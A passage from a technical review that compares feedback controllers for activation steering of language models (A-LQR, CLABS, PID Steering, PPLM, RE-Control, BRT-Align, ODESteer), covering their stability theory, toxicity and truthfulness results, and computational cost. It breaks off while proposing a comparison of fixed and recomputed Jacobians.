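With one number per layer and all penalties equal to 1, a last layer that doubles deviations has a gain of 1, and a deviation entering it incurs a total penalty of 3 times its square. If the last layer halves deviations instead, its gain is 0.25 and the total penalty is 1.125 times the square. The layer before it has a Jacobian of 1 in both cases, but its gain is 0.75 in the first and 0.53 in the second. The regulator corrects more strongly at a layer when later layers will amplify the remaining deviation. A controller that treats each layer separately can't make this adjustment.

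During generation, the controller applies the fixed-model feedback rule at each layer with the stored gains:

$$u_k = (s_k^* - v_k^\top h_k)\,K_k v_k$$

$K_k$ and $v_k$ don't change, so $K_k v_k$ is one fixed vector per layer. A-LQR therefore steers in a fixed direction with variable strength, like the context-dependent method of Hsu and colleagues. The Jacobians determine that direction and how strongly each layer responds.

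Storing the full matrices took 2.0 GB for Llama-3-8B, on top of 9.6 GB for the model. An operator who steers a single feature could store only the products $K_k v_k$, which would take about half a megabyte. A-LQR slowed Llama-3-8B from 47 to 34 tokens per second and Qwen-2.5-14B from 32 to 22, while adding a fixed vector barely slowed either model. Skifstad and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the matrix multiplications. But their controller without Jacobians was about as slow, so much of the slowdown probably comes from measuring and intervening at every layer.

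### What the tracking theorem covers

Skifstad and colleagues prove a bound on how far a steered activation can stray from the operating path. Let $\Phi_{k,j}$ be the product of the matrices $J_i - K_i$ from layer $j$ to layer $k-1$, or the identity if $k=j$. Then

$$\|\delta_k\| \le \|\Phi_{k,1}\|\,\|\delta_1\| + \sum_{i=1}^{k-1}\|\Phi_{k,i+1}\|\Big(\|\varepsilon_i\| + \frac{L_i}{2}\|\delta_i\|^2\Big)$$

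This is the error recursion from dynamical systems theory with $J_i - K_i$ in place of $J_i$, because the feedback removes part of each deviation. The last term is the linearization's remainder. The vector $\varepsilon_i$ is the mismatch between layer $i$'s output on the average activation and the average activation at the next layer. If the matrices $J_i - K_i$ contract strongly enough, errors from early layers fade before the last layer.

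The theorem covers the layers of one forward pass and takes the initial deviation $\delta_1$ as given. Each new token brings a new $\delta_1$ that depends on which token the model picked, and the layer functions change along with the key-value cache. A-LQR responds at every token, so a large initial deviation at token 300 is corrected during that token's forward pass, but the theorem does not bound how large that deviation can be.

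There is also a gap between the controller in the proof and the one that runs. The proof assumes $u_k = -K_k\delta_k$, which corrects the deviation in every direction. The implemented rule measures only the projection. Written in terms of the same deviation, it is

$$u_k = -K_k v_k v_k^\top\delta_k + (s_k^* - v_k^\top\bar h_k)\,K_k v_k$$

So the matrix that governs deviations is $J_k - K_k v_k v_k^\top$, not $J_k - K_k$. If every layer stretched all deviations by 10% and every gain were 0.6 in all directions, the controller in the proof would halve each deviation at every layer. The implemented controller would halve only the component along $v_k$, and the rest would grow about tenfold over 24 layers. Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so at each layer the controller measures one direction and leaves 2,303 unmeasured. It corrects deviations in those directions only if later layers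 turn them toward the measured one.

A corollary applies the bound to the projection itself, and its proof assumes that the operating path already lies at the setpoint. For this to hold, the average projection of the desired texts must equal $\lambda\mu_k$ at every layer, which a single $\lambda$ cannot generally achieve. If it does not hold, the second term in the formula above adds a constant push that the corollary does not include.

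Skifstad and colleagues also tested the bound. They recorded several operating paths, linearized around each, and made the model track them from random prompts. At each layer they computed the remainder, divided it by half the squared deviation, and used the largest result as $L_i$. The bound then held at every layer in 10 tracking runs in Gemma-2-2B. They don't describe a separate set of runs for this comparison. If the same runs supplied the constants, the bound had to hold, because each $L_i$ is at least as large as the value computed from any of those runs. The test would then confirm the algebra but not show that the constants are large enough for new prompts.

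Tracking a recorded path also appears to use feedback on the whole deviation, as in the proof, and the linearization was computed for that path, whereas A-LQR uses one average path for all prompts. Two harder tests are closer to A-LQR's setup. In one, the model had to track a path from a code prompt while it processed Japanese text, and in the other it received adversarial prompts. In both tests, the bound became looser but the actual tracking error stayed stable.

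### Toxicity and truthfulness

Skifstad and colleagues measured toxicity on 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of web text openings. They used a classifier to judge the continuations, which were at most 100 tokens long, and repeated the test five times. They also measured perplexity, which is higher when the text is less predictable to another language model. Higher perplexity usually means less fluent text.

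They measured truthfulness with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and limited answers to 50 tokens. The score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, so a model cannot score well by refusing to answer. To check whether the truthfulness steering made the model less capable, they ran MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, with the steering on.

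| Model | Toxic continuations | Perplexity | TruthfulQA score | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.16% → 0.18% | 8.95 → 12.26 | 48.6 → 67.8 | 51.9% → 48.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 3.40% → 0.12% | 8.96 → 22.35 | 41.6 → 60.6 | 67.8% → 65.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.14% → 0.12% | 6.74 → 8.35 | 46.2 → 63.6 | 64.7% → 65.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 3.26% → 0.12% | 8.30 → 9.01 | 53.2 → 76.3 | 78.8% → 71.7% |
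| Qwen-2.5-32B | 3.72% → 0.22% | 8.61 → 8.83 | 55.3 → 84.7 | 82.8% → 75.4% |

A-LQR removed nearly all toxic continuations, but simpler steering can also remove most of them. In Gemma-2-2B, about 42 of 1,000 continuations were toxic without steering, about 5 with Mean-AcT, which adds fixed vectors computed layer by layer, and about 2 with A-LQR. A-LQR thus left about three fewer toxic continuations per thousand than Mean-AcT, but its perplexity was 37% higher, while Mean-AcT did not raise perplexity. Toxicity steering hardly changed MMLU accuracy in any of these models.

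Truthfulness steering had larger benefits and larger side effects. The two biggest models gained the most on TruthfulQA and lost about 7 percentage points on MMLU. ODESteer, a competing method, reached 71.6 on TruthfulQA in Qwen-2.5-14B and lost less than 1 point on MMLU. The steering vectors came from true and false answers in TruthfulQA's multiple-choice version, so part of the gain may reflect that benchmark's definition of truthfulness.

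Neither test reports the effect by token position, so the results show that gains computed once worked over 50 and 100 tokens, but not whether the effect was weakening by the end. A controller that measures the activation at every token is more likely to keep working than a fixed steering vector, and a test with 1,000-token answers would show whether it does.

In another experiment, Skifstad and colleagues steered towards football and church at once, with the same $\lambda$ for both. At $\lambda = 1$, football appeared in 61% of texts and church in 18%. At $\lambda = 2.5$, they appeared in 90% and 62%. A higher setpoint made both concepts more common, but the setpoint alone did not predict how often each would appear.

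### What the Jacobians add

Skifstad and colleagues built a second controller, S-PID, to separate the benefit of feedback from that of the Jacobians. S-PID uses the same directions and setpoints as A-LQR and also measures the projection during generation, but it computes its push without a linear model. A PID controller combines a proportional term based on the current error, an integral term based on the sum of past errors, and a derivative term based on how fast the error is changing.

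They compared both controllers on highly toxic prompts at several setpoints. The table gives the share of toxic continuations, then the share of unique word pairs in the output, which is low when the text repeats itself.

| $\lambda$ | Gemma-2-2B, S-PID | Gemma-2-2B, A-LQR | Llama-3-8B, S-PID | Llama-3-8B, A-LQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 33.2% / 0.62 | 33.2% / 0.62 | 39.7% / 0.69 | 39.7% / 0.69 |
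| 0.5 | 13.9% / 0.68 | 19.2% / 0.63 | 15.0% / 0.72 | 19.2% / 0.62 |
| 1 | 4.5% / 0.66 | 12.4% / 0.62 | 2.7% / 0.54 | 13.2% / 0.61 |
| 1.5 | 0.4% / 0.58 | 6.9% / 0.63 | 0.7% / 0.27 | 7.6% / 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.0% / 0.26 | 2.4% / 0.62 | 0.3% / 0.19 | 3.7% / 0.58 |
| 2.5 | not tested | 1.0% / 0.56 | not tested | 1.3% / 0.55 |

At mild setpoints, S-PID removed more toxicity than A-LQR in all six models tested. At a $\lambda$ of 2, S-PID's text was usually incoherent, while A-LQR's text kept most of its variety even at 2.5. Skifstad and colleagues suggest that the Jacobians help A-LQR find gentler interventions when the target is extreme.

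However, the same $\lambda$ can produce different amounts of steering in the two methods. A-LQR penalizes both the tracking error and the size of the push, so it will usually stop short of the setpoint. It seems fairer to compare settings that leave about the same toxicity. In Gemma-2-2B, S-PID at 1.5 does slightly better than A-LQR at 2.5, with less toxicity and slightly more varied text. In Llama-3-8B, A-LQR at 2.5 beats S-PID at 1 on both measures. A-LQR also leads in the two Qwen models, S-PID leads in Gemma-2-9B, and Llama-3.2-1B is mixed. The Jacobians seem to help in some models and not in others.

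Word variety is an imperfect measure of coherence because random words are also varied. In the main toxicity tests, S-PID raised the perplexity of Qwen-2.5-3B from 9 to 376, yet the share of unique word pairs rose from 0.67 to 0.84. In the small models, A-LQR's advantage is clearer in perplexity, which was 22 in Qwen-2.5-3B, compared with 376 under S-PID, and 12 in Llama-3.2-1B, compared with 192. In Qwen-2.5-32B, the two controllers were practically equal in both toxicity and perplexity.

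S-PID also differs from A-LQR in having integral and derivative terms, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the Jacobians. A cleaner test would keep A-LQR's regulator and penalties but replace every $J_k$ with the identity matrix. $K_k v_k$ would then point in the same direction as $v_k$ if the penalties treat all directions equally, and any difference in results from the original A-LQR would come from the Jacobians. Another test could use Jacobians computed from an unrelated set of texts. If these worked equally well, the Jacobians' benefit would come from something general about the layers, not from an accurate linear model of the current text.

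### Feedback from token to token

A-LQR carries no memory from one token to the next. Eshraghi and colleagues apply feedback across tokens with CLABS (Closed-Loop Adaptive Bernoulli Steering). Their controller decides only which tokens to steer, so they can compare it with other methods at a fixed budget, the share of tokens an operator is willing to steer.

At each token, CLABS measures the projection at one layer and expresses it as $\hat s_t$, in standard deviations from its average on calibration texts. It computes the error and a running average of past errors, and turns both into a probability:

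$$e_t = s^* - \hat s_t, \qquad \bar e_t = (1-\beta)\,\bar e_{t-1} + \beta\,e_t, \qquad p_t = p_0 + \kappa_p e_t + \kappa_i\bar e_t$$

The controller then steers the token with probability $p_t$, clipped to between 0 and 1. The gain $\kappa_p$ sets how strongly it responds to the error at the current token, and $\kappa_i$ sets how strongly it responds to errors that persist over roughly the last $1/\beta$ tokens. The bias $p_0$ sets how often it steers when there is no error.

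Written out, the linear rule that Eshraghi and colleagues assume for the alignment is

$$\hat s_{t+1} = \phi\,\hat s_t + (1-\phi)\,b + g\,m_t + \text{noise}$$

Here $m_t$ is 1 if the controller steered token $t$ and 0 otherwise. The persistence $\phi$ is the share of the alignment that carries over to the next token, $g$ is the steering gain, and $b$ is the level at which the unsteered model settles. The average error converges to a fixed value if

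$$0 \le \phi - g\kappa_p < 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0 \le g\kappa_i < \frac{(2-\beta)(1+\phi-g\kappa_p)}{\beta}$$

and the offset that remains is

$$e_\infty = \frac{(1-\phi)(s^*-b) - g\,p_0}{1-\phi+g(\kappa_p+\kappa_i)}$$

Suppose the persistence is 0.8, the steering gain 0.5, the setpoint 1, the unsteered level 0 and the bias 0.2. The numerator is then $0.2 - 0.1 = 0.1$. With a proportional gain of 0.4, the denominator is 0.4, so the offset is 0.25. Adding an integral gain of 0.4 raises the denominator to 0.6 and reduces the offset to 0.167. If $\beta$ is 0.2, the stability condition allows $g\kappa_i$ up to 14.4, far above the 0.2 used here.

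The last column of the table shows what happens if the text changes subject and the unsteered level falls from 0 to −0.5:

| Controller | Offset | Share of tokens steered | Offset after the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0.50 | 20% | 1.00 |
| Proportional | 0.25 | 30% | 0.50 |
| Proportional and integral | 0.167 | 33% | 0.33 |

Without feedback, the alignment falls by the full 0.5. With both terms, it falls by only a third of that, although the controller's only information about the change of subject is the measured projection.

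An ordinary integral term would remove the offset completely, because it keeps growing until the error is zero. The running average in CLABS gives old errors less and less weight. At steady state it equals the current error, so it only acts as extra proportional gain. These offsets are averages over time. In the example with only proportional feedback, the random decisions about which tokens to steer make the alignment fluctuate with a standard deviation of about 0.28, which is larger than the offset.

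The smaller offsets in the table come from steering more tokens. In the linear model, the average alignment is

$$b + \frac{g\,\bar p}{1-\phi}$$

where $\bar p$ is the share of tokens steered. It does not matter which tokens these are. So the model used to prove stability also predicts that CLABS has no advantage over random choice at an equal budget. Eshraghi and colleagues agree that choosing tokens helps only because a push works better at some tokens than at others, which the model leaves out. They also readjust $p_0$ for each set of gains to keep the budget constant, so the formula for the offset does not predict which method wins.

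Eshraghi and colleagues steered Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B away from toxicity and towards fear or sadness, in outputs of up to 128 tokens. The best methods for choosing which tokens to steer were CLABS and a simpler rule that picks the tokens with the lowest projection. When the fewest tokens were steered, these two methods changed the behaviour two to three times as much as random choice or rules based on the model's uncertainty. On the two emotion targets, CLABS achieved 89% to 92% of the effect of steering every token while steering about half of them.

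They tested each part of the controller separately in Gemma 2 2B, steering half of the tokens in outputs of up to 64 tokens. Without steering, the perplexity was 8.4.

| Controller | Reduction in toxicity score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0.12 | 9.8 |
| Integral only | 0.15 | 9.0 |
| Proportional only | 0.21 | 8.9 |
| Both | 0.24 | 8.6 |

Most of the improvement came from responding to the current token. The memory of past errors added 0.03, with a standard deviation of 0.02 across three runs, so the evidence for its benefit is weaker. In a general helpfulness test with answers of up to 256 tokens, judges preferred toxicity-steered answers from both CLABS and the memoryless rule to unsteered ones at every budget. Steering every token raised the perplexity of Gemma's answers from 23 to 41, while CLABS at half the budget raised it only to 24.

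The stability result probably does not describe the controller used in the experiments. The proof requires $p_t$ to stay between 0 and 1 without being cut off. The proportional gain was 1.0, so a change of one standard deviation in alignment moves $p_t$ by 1, the whole distance from never steering to always steering. If alignment is normally distributed and varies as much during steering as in the calibration texts, the formula gives a value between 0 and 1 for at most 38% of tokens. CLABS would then mostly turn steering fully on or off, which could explain why the simpler rule does almost as well.

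### Controllers that do not linearize during generation

PID Steering sounds like S-PID but takes no measurements during generation. Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, use the difference in means $r_k$ between desired and undesired training prompts as the error at layer $k$, and combine the errors of successive layers into

$$u_k = K_p r_k + K_i\sum_{j<k} r_j + K_d(r_k - r_{k-1})$$

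The version of PID Steering used against toxicity steers the training prompts at one layer before measuring the error at the next. This feedback loop runs once, on the training prompts, and produces one vector per layer. The vectors then stay the same during generation, whatever the model writes.

Its theory describes the average error over the training prompts, $\bar r_k$, as it moves through the layers:

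$$\bar r_{k+1} = \bar J_k\,\bar r_k - \bar J_k\,u_k + w_k$$

$\bar J_k$ is an average of local Jacobians, and the disturbance $w_k$ collects differences between prompts. With proportional control alone, a constant disturbance leaves a permanent error. With an integral term, Nguyen and colleagues prove that a bounded disturbance causes only a bounded error if

$$q + M\,K_i < 1$$

where $M$ limits how much $\bar J_k$ can stretch a vector and $q$ limits the same for $\bar J_k(1-K_p)$. For example, if no layer stretches errors by more than 20% and $K_p$ is 0.5, the integral gain has to stay below one third. The integral term then cancels the part of the disturbance that a push can reach. The derivative term reduces overshoot.

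Cancelling a disturbance takes multiple layers, and a language model has only a few dozen. Nguyen and colleagues showed that in both an untrained 150-layer model and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the error levelled off above zero with proportional control and came close to zero with the full controller. The full controller's extra terms lowered the toxicity rate from 0.68% to 0.51% in Gemma-2-2B and from 1.21% to 0.72% in Llama-3-8B, but the ranges of variation across ten runs overlap. When Skifstad and colleagues ran the method themselves, it also worked in these two models. It did not help in Qwen-2.5-14B, where 3.5% of continuations were toxic with steering and 3.3% without.

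Cheng, Baroni and Amo Alonso (2024), in *Linearly Controlled Language Generation with Performative Guarantees*, do measure the current activation and avoid Jacobians altogether. They train a linear classifier at each layer to estimate the probability that a text is toxic. If the estimate at the current token exceeds a limit $p$, their controller adds the shortest push that brings it down to the limit. Otherwise it adds nothing:

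$$u = \frac{\ln(1/p - 1) - w^\top h}{\|w\|^2}\,w$$

The vector $w$ points towards the classifier's non-toxic class. Suppose the limit is 20%, $w$ has length 2 and $w^\top h$ is 0.4, which corresponds to a 40% probability of toxicity. To meet the limit, $w^\top h$ must reach $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$, so the controller adds about $0.25\,w$, a vector of length 0.49. This rule never pushes a harmless text back towards toxicity, whereas A-LQR does so when the projection exceeds its setpoint.

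Cheng and colleagues first set up a problem that included the effect of each push on later layers. They dropped this part because it has no simple solution, and solved each layer separately. As a result, their guarantee doesn't depend on any linearization of the model. Right after each push, the classifier's estimate is at or below the limit, however many tokens the model has already generated.

The solution ensures only that the activation satisfies the classifier, although Cheng and colleagues describe the output as guaranteed, in probability, to stay in the allowed region. If the classifier misses an activation that leads to toxic text, the output can still be toxic. They trained the classifier on the last tokens of complete user comments, so it may be less reliable in the middle of a generated sentence or on activations that steering has changed. Their tests used three models with 7 to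 8 billion parameters and at most 50 new tokens.

The methods thus differ in what they measure while the model writes and in what their theorems cover:

| Method | Measured during generation | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|
| A-LQR | Projection at every layer | Distance from a reference path across the layers of one pass, if the controller corrects the whole deviation |
| CLABS | Projection at one layer, with a memory of past tokens | Average alignment along the text, if alignment follows the assumed linear rule |
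| PID Steering | Nothing | Average error of the training prompts across layers |
| Cheng and colleagues' controller | Estimate of a linear classifier at every layer | The classifier's estimate right after each push |

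## Recomputing the linear model during generation

A-LQR keeps the same gains for a whole answer, however far the activations move from those used to compute the gains. A relinearizing controller instead computes a new Jacobian or gradient at intervals and uses it to calculate the next pushes. Each update removes the error from reusing an old Jacobian, $(J_t-J_0)\,\delta$, but not the remainder of the linear approximation, and it takes extra computation.

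### The control loop

In its simplest form, the loop runs while the model processes one token:

1. The controller reads the current activation $h_t$.
2. It computes the gradient $q_t$ of a score $m$, such as the margin between two answers, at that activation.
3. It chooses the push $u$ that the linear model rates best among those no longer than a limit $\rho$.
4. It runs the remaining layers with and without the push, using the same key-value cache, and compares the actual change in the score with the predicted one.
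5. If the two roughly agree, it keeps the push and the model draws a token. If not, it deletes the cache entries from the trial, shrinks $\rho$ and goes back to step 3.
6. At the next token it computes a new gradient, or keeps the old one if the last prediction was accurate.

The comparison in step 4 is a ratio:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{m(h_t+u)-m(h_t)}{q_t^\top u}$$

Trust-region methods in numerical optimization use the same kind of ratio to set the maximum step size for a local model. A common rule shrinks this maximum when the ratio is below about one quarter and enlarges it when the ratio is above about three quarters. A larger improvement than predicted is good in optimization, but a steering controller also needs an upper limit on the ratio, because a push with twice its predicted effect can overshoot.

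The scalar map $x_{t+1} = 0.9x_t + 0.1x_t^2 + u_t$ illustrates the test. Suppose the map starts at rest at 0 and the operator gives it a single push. The true state five steps later must be within 25% of the linear model's prediction. A push of 1.0 fails because the prediction is 0.59 and the true value is 1.00, a ratio of 1.69. A push of 0.5 also fails, with a prediction of 0.30 and a true value of 0.38, a ratio of 1.28. The controller accepts a push of 0.25, which gives 0.148 and 0.166, a ratio of 1.12.

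Controllers for machines usually plan several steps ahead, so they need a Jacobian for each step of the plan. Buerger and Cannon's controller starts from the measured state, simulates the nonlinear system under the current plan, and linearizes at every point of the predicted path. It then solves for the best change to the plan within fixed bounds. If no acceptable change exists, it uses a line search to move the path back towards the last one that worked, computes new Jacobians there and solves again. It carries out only the first step of the plan before measuring the state and starting over. Its guarantees hold even with a single linearization per time step.

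Iterative LQR applies the same idea to the linear quadratic regulator. It linearizes along a path, computes gains backwards from the last step, runs the true system with those gains, and linearizes again along the resulting path. A-LQR in effect stops after the first round. More rounds would be straightforward across the layers of one forward pass, where the steered path is easy to compute. Across tokens, however, each new set of gains could change the generated text, so the model might no longer follow the path used to compute them.

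### What a fresh derivative repairs

A linear model computed at 0 assigns the scalar map a slope of 0.9 at every state. The true slope at 0.5, the edge of the contracting region, is 1.0. Suppose a constant push of 0.025 holds the state at 0.5 and a disturbance moves it up by 0.1. The model computed at 0 predicts that 0.035 of the disturbance remains after ten steps. A model recomputed at 0.5 predicts 0.100, and the true value is 0.111.

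The old slope can also lead to a gain that is too weak. Suppose the operator wants to hold the state at 1.0 and have disturbances shrink by 15% per step. With a slope of 0.9, a gain of 0.05 looks sufficient. But the true slope at 1.0 is 1.1, so small disturbances would grow by 5% per step. After a refresh, the controller would use a gain of 0.25, and small disturbances would shrink by the intended 15%.

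Recomputing the linear model doesn't help when the push is too large for any local model. It centers the valid range $2\tau g/L$ on the current state, but the curvature $L$ still limits the size of that range. Shih and colleagues took their derivative at the same state where they added the vector, and it still did not account for the effect of their very long pushes. The controller can divide a long push into short steps and compute a new gradient after each, as in Zhang's *AROMA*. This can bring the score to its target, but the final activation may still be unlike any that the model reaches on its own.

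Recomputing the derivative also doesn't predict which token the model will sample. In the example with "kilograms" and "pounds", the logits were exactly linear in the steering strength, so recomputing could not have improved the linear model. Once the model has written "pounds", the controller can linearize around the new text, but its earlier predictions for the old text are no longer useful.

The third limit is the score itself. If the score measures the behaviour poorly, a fresh gradient raises the score more efficiently without improving the behaviour. *Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) warns that if nothing holds the updates back, the text soon turns into unrealistic examples that fool the classifier.

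### Gradients at every token

Their method, PPLM, is an early example of steering with derivatives computed during generation. It combines GPT-2, in a version with 345 million parameters, with a small attribute model that estimates how likely a text is to have a property $a$. The attribute model can be a list of words on a topic or a single trained layer. At each token, PPLM changes the key-value cache $H_t$ by repeating the update

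$$\Delta H_t \leftarrow \Delta H_t + \alpha\,\frac{\nabla \log p(a\mid H_t+\Delta H_t)}{\|\nabla \log p(a\mid H_t+\Delta H_t)\|^{\gamma}}$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\gamma$ sets how strongly the rule normalizes the gradient. Dathathri and colleagues used 3 to 10 updates per token, then ran the model again on the altered cache to get the next token. The updates in effect change how the model reads the text so far. To save computation, an operator can restrict them to the most recent positions.

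PPLM guards against unnatural text in two ways. It penalizes each update for moving the next-token distribution away from the original model's, and it samples each token from a weighted geometric mean of the altered and original distributions, with a weight of 0.8 to 0.95 on the altered one. Both keep the text close to what GPT-2 would write, but neither checks whether the gradient predicted the change correctly. PPLM relinearizes often, but its step size and number of updates are fixed, so it has no trust-region test.

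Kong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Representation Editing*, made each gradient much cheaper by taking it through a small separate network. Their method, RE-Control, trains this value function to predict, from the model's final-layer state at any token, the reward that the finished answer will get. The target at the last token is the score from a reward model, and the target at each earlier token is the network's own estimate one token later. During generation the controller starts with $u = 0$ and repeats

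$$u \leftarrow u + \alpha\,\nabla V(s_t + u)$$

a set number of times, where $s_t$ is the state and $V$ the value function. A small step size and few repetitions keep the push short.

The RE-Control push does not use the language model's own Jacobian. *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space* (2025) describes the push $u$ as an addition to the vector that enters the output matrix $W$, so the logits change by exactly $Wu$, with no linearization error before the softmax. The push does not change the cache, so it can affect later text only through the sampled token. Any prediction of how that token will affect later text must therefore come from the value function.

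Kong and colleagues compared RE-Control with static representation editing, which adds a fixed vector throughout generation. They used prompts from a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. The win rate is the share of answers that GPT-4 preferred to the better of the dataset's two responses to the same prompt.

| Method | Vicuna-7B, win rate | Vicuna-7B, hours | Falcon-7B, win rate | Falcon-7B, hours |
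|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 57.6% | 0.60 | 42.3% | 0.67 |
| Static editing | 64.3% | 0.65 | 52.6% | 0.56 |
| RE-Control | 75.6% | 0.85 | 58.0% | 1.93 |

This is some evidence that a push that depends on the current state works better than a constant one. It doesn't isolate the benefit of refreshing the push, because the two methods may also differ in how their directions were learned and in the strength of the push. On Falcon, a suitable prompt alone raised the average reward from 3.44 to 4.01, while RE-Control raised it only to 3.51.

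Much of the work in RE-Control happens before generation. *Test-time reward-guided alignment* notes that Kong and colleagues trained the value function on 349,000 prompts from one dataset. *Pref-CTRL* (2026) keeps the same editing rule and adds training objectives that use pairs of preferred and rejected answers. It describes the value network as two layers of 4,096 units. For a language model of that width, this is about 34 million weights, or 0.5% of a 7-billion-parameter model. Counting operations alone, about a hundred updates take as much computation as one extra pass of the language model for one token.

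### Searching without a gradient

Karnik and Bansal (2025), in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, also check a learned value at every token, but they compute no derivative. They use reachability analysis, a method from robotics for identifying which states lead a system into a failure region. Here the failure region is offensive text, as labeled by a classifier. The value function $V(z_t)$ estimates the worst classifier score on the rest of the path, assuming greedy decoding and no steering. Their controller, BRT-Align, acts only when $V$ is at or below a threshold. It then samples steering vectors from a ball of radius $R$ and adds the one that gives the highest $V$.

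BRT-Align evaluates the value function directly at the pushed state, so it doesn't need the push to be small. The table covers the version of BRT-Align trained along whole paths and includes only prompts that led to offensive text without steering. The second column compares the chosen radius with the largest activation norm at the steered layer.

| Model | Radius / largest norm | Safe answers, RE-Control | Safe answers, BRT-Align | Seconds per answer, RE-Control / BRT-Align |
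|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 125% | 33% | 85% | 3.0 / 0.8 |
| Falcon-7B | 102% | 17% | 54% | 3.3 / 1.0 |
| Ministral-8B | 37% | 38% | 69% | 4.1 / 1.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 28% | 40% | 67% | 11.7 / 2.4 |
| Llama-2-7B | 4% | 48% | 73% | 5.8 / 0.9 |

A few positions can have much larger activations than the rest, so the pushes may be a larger share of a typical activation than these ratios suggest. In thousands of dimensions, nearly all points in a ball lie close to its surface, and a random direction is almost at right angles to any given one. With uniform sampling, most of each push would therefore be unrelated to the direction that raises the value fastest. This may partly explain why the answers fitted their prompts less well. In one example, the steered Llama 2 asked the reader to imagine being in the shoes of a snowstorm. In Qwen2-1.5B, the similarity between prompt and answer was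 0.47 with BRT-Align and 0.56 with RE-Control.

These results don't show that searching beats recomputing a gradient. In this test RE-Control's value function detected almost none of Llama-2-7B's unsafe completions, so its gradient contained little useful information, however often the controller recomputed it. Karnik and Bansal also moved RE-Control from the last layer to layer 20, although its detection was even worse at the last layer. The classifier that labelled the training data also judged the final answers, which favours a method that maximizes its score.

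### Many small steps at one activation

A third approach recomputes the direction while it moves a single activation. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ODESteer*, describe steering with a differential equation. If $v(a)$ is the steering direction at activation $a$, the activation should follow

$$\dot a(t) = v(a(t))$$

for a set time. *Understanding the Theoretical Foundations of Deep Neural Networks through Differential Equations* (2026) explains that ordinary activation addition is one step of Euler's method for this equation, which follows the initial direction in a straight line. Zhao and colleagues criticize the reliance on single steps and take their directions from barrier functions, which control engineers use to keep a system inside a safe region.

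A one-dimensional example shows how a single step can overshoot. Let $v(a) = 1 - a$, which always points towards 1, and start at 0. One step of size 2 ends at 2. Ten steps of size 0.2, with $v$ recomputed before each, end at 0.89, close to the exact solution of 0.86.

Zhao and colleagues report that ODESteer improves on earlier steering methods by 5.7% on TruthfulQA and 2.4% on RealToxicityPrompts. When Skifstad and colleagues ran ODESteer, it slowed Llama-3-8B from 47 to 41 tokens per second, a smaller slowdown than A-LQR caused. ODESteer recomputes its steering direction from the barrier function, so its steps do not update any model of how later layers or tokens respond.

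### A controller for video

*Activation Steering of Video Generation Models via Reduced-Order Linear Optimal Control* (Hong, Chan and colleagues, 2026) extends A-LQR to text-to-video models, which start from random noise and remove it over a set number of steps. For a 41-frame clip, one state in the paper's example model has about 88 million numbers, so storing a full Jacobian would take more than 30 petabytes.

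To avoid this, Hong and colleagues keep only a few directions. They collect the differences between activations for prompts with and without the target feature, and find the low-dimensional subspace that contains most of them. If $P_s$ projects a state at step $s$ onto this subspace, the reduced Jacobian is

$$\tilde A_s = P_{s+1}\,A_s\,P_s^\top$$

Automatic differentiation can compute the columns of the reduced model's matrix one at a time, without building the full matrix $A_s$. But the reduced model ignores any effect a steering push has outside the subspace.

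Like A-LQR, this controller measures the state during generation but reuses its gains for new prompts. It still has a separate linear model for every layer and every denoising step, which is possible because the schedule is the same for all videos and the state always has the same size. Text has no such schedule. The 50th token of a recipe has little in common with the 50th token of a proof, so a table of Jacobians by token number would probably be of little use. Denoising also involves no choice between discrete tokens, so the chain of derivatives can run through the whole generation. The subspace could still carry over to language models. Computing a Jacobian reduced to 20 directions takes 20 products per layer, compared with 4,096 for the full matrix in Llama-3-8B.

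### What refreshing costs

Skifstad and colleagues needed 13 GB of memory to compute the Jacobians directly for Qwen2.5-14B, on top of 26 GB for the model. A slower method that works through one direction at a time needed 4 GB on top of a 13.6 GB model. For Llama-3.1-70B, even the slower method needed 28 GB on top of the model's 41 GB. A controller that recomputes the Jacobians during generation has to keep this memory free throughout.

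Recomputing the linear model also requires computing new gains. For Llama-3-8B, the Riccati recursion that computes them needs several multiplications of 4,096 × 4,096 matrices at each of the 32 layers. Just one such multiplication per layer takes roughly 270 times as many operations as generating a token.

If the controller needs only a few strong directions, it can use power iteration, which takes about 15 forward passes for one pair of layers. The table shows the estimated extra work for a 1,000-token answer, which takes about 1,000 one-token passes without steering. The estimates assume that earlier cache entries are held constant when computing derivatives, so each pass covers only the current token.

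| What the controller recomputes | Every token | Every 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of one score, one update | 1,000 forward and backward passes | 20 |
| Gradient of one score, ten updates as in PPLM | 10,000 forward and backward passes | 200 |
| Leading directions for one pair of layers | 15,000 passes | 300 passes |
| Full Jacobians of all layers, width 4,096 | about 4 million products | about 82,000 products |

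Finding new directions at every token would thus make generation take about 16 times as much computation, while doing so every 50 tokens would add 30%. The real slowdown could be smaller, because a graphics processor can compute many products at once and power iteration needs fewer rounds if it starts from the previous directions. A controller that also uses derivatives with respect to earlier positions would need more computation as the text grows.

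A fixed schedule recomputes the Jacobian unnecessarily if it stays accurate for 200 tokens and then changes at a new paragraph. The agreement test from the control loop takes only one extra pass, so the controller could run it every few tokens and refresh the Jacobian only when the prediction fails. This would still not provide a formal guarantee. Fang and colleagues point out that many real-time controllers linearize around each new path but leave the linearization error out of their safety calculations, giving up formal guarantees for speed.

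### The missing comparison

Existing experiments do not show whether recomputing the Jacobians during generation would steer long answers better than keeping them fixed. Skifstad and colleagues compared A-LQR with other methods, but not with a version that recomputes the Jacobians. Kong and colleagues compared a fixed edit with a changing one, but neither edit used the language model's Jacobian. *FishBack* compared reused and recomputed Jacobians, but only for repeated steps at one state.

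A direct test could give four versions of the same controller the same steering directions, setpoints and penalties:

- Jacobians computed once, as in A-LQR.
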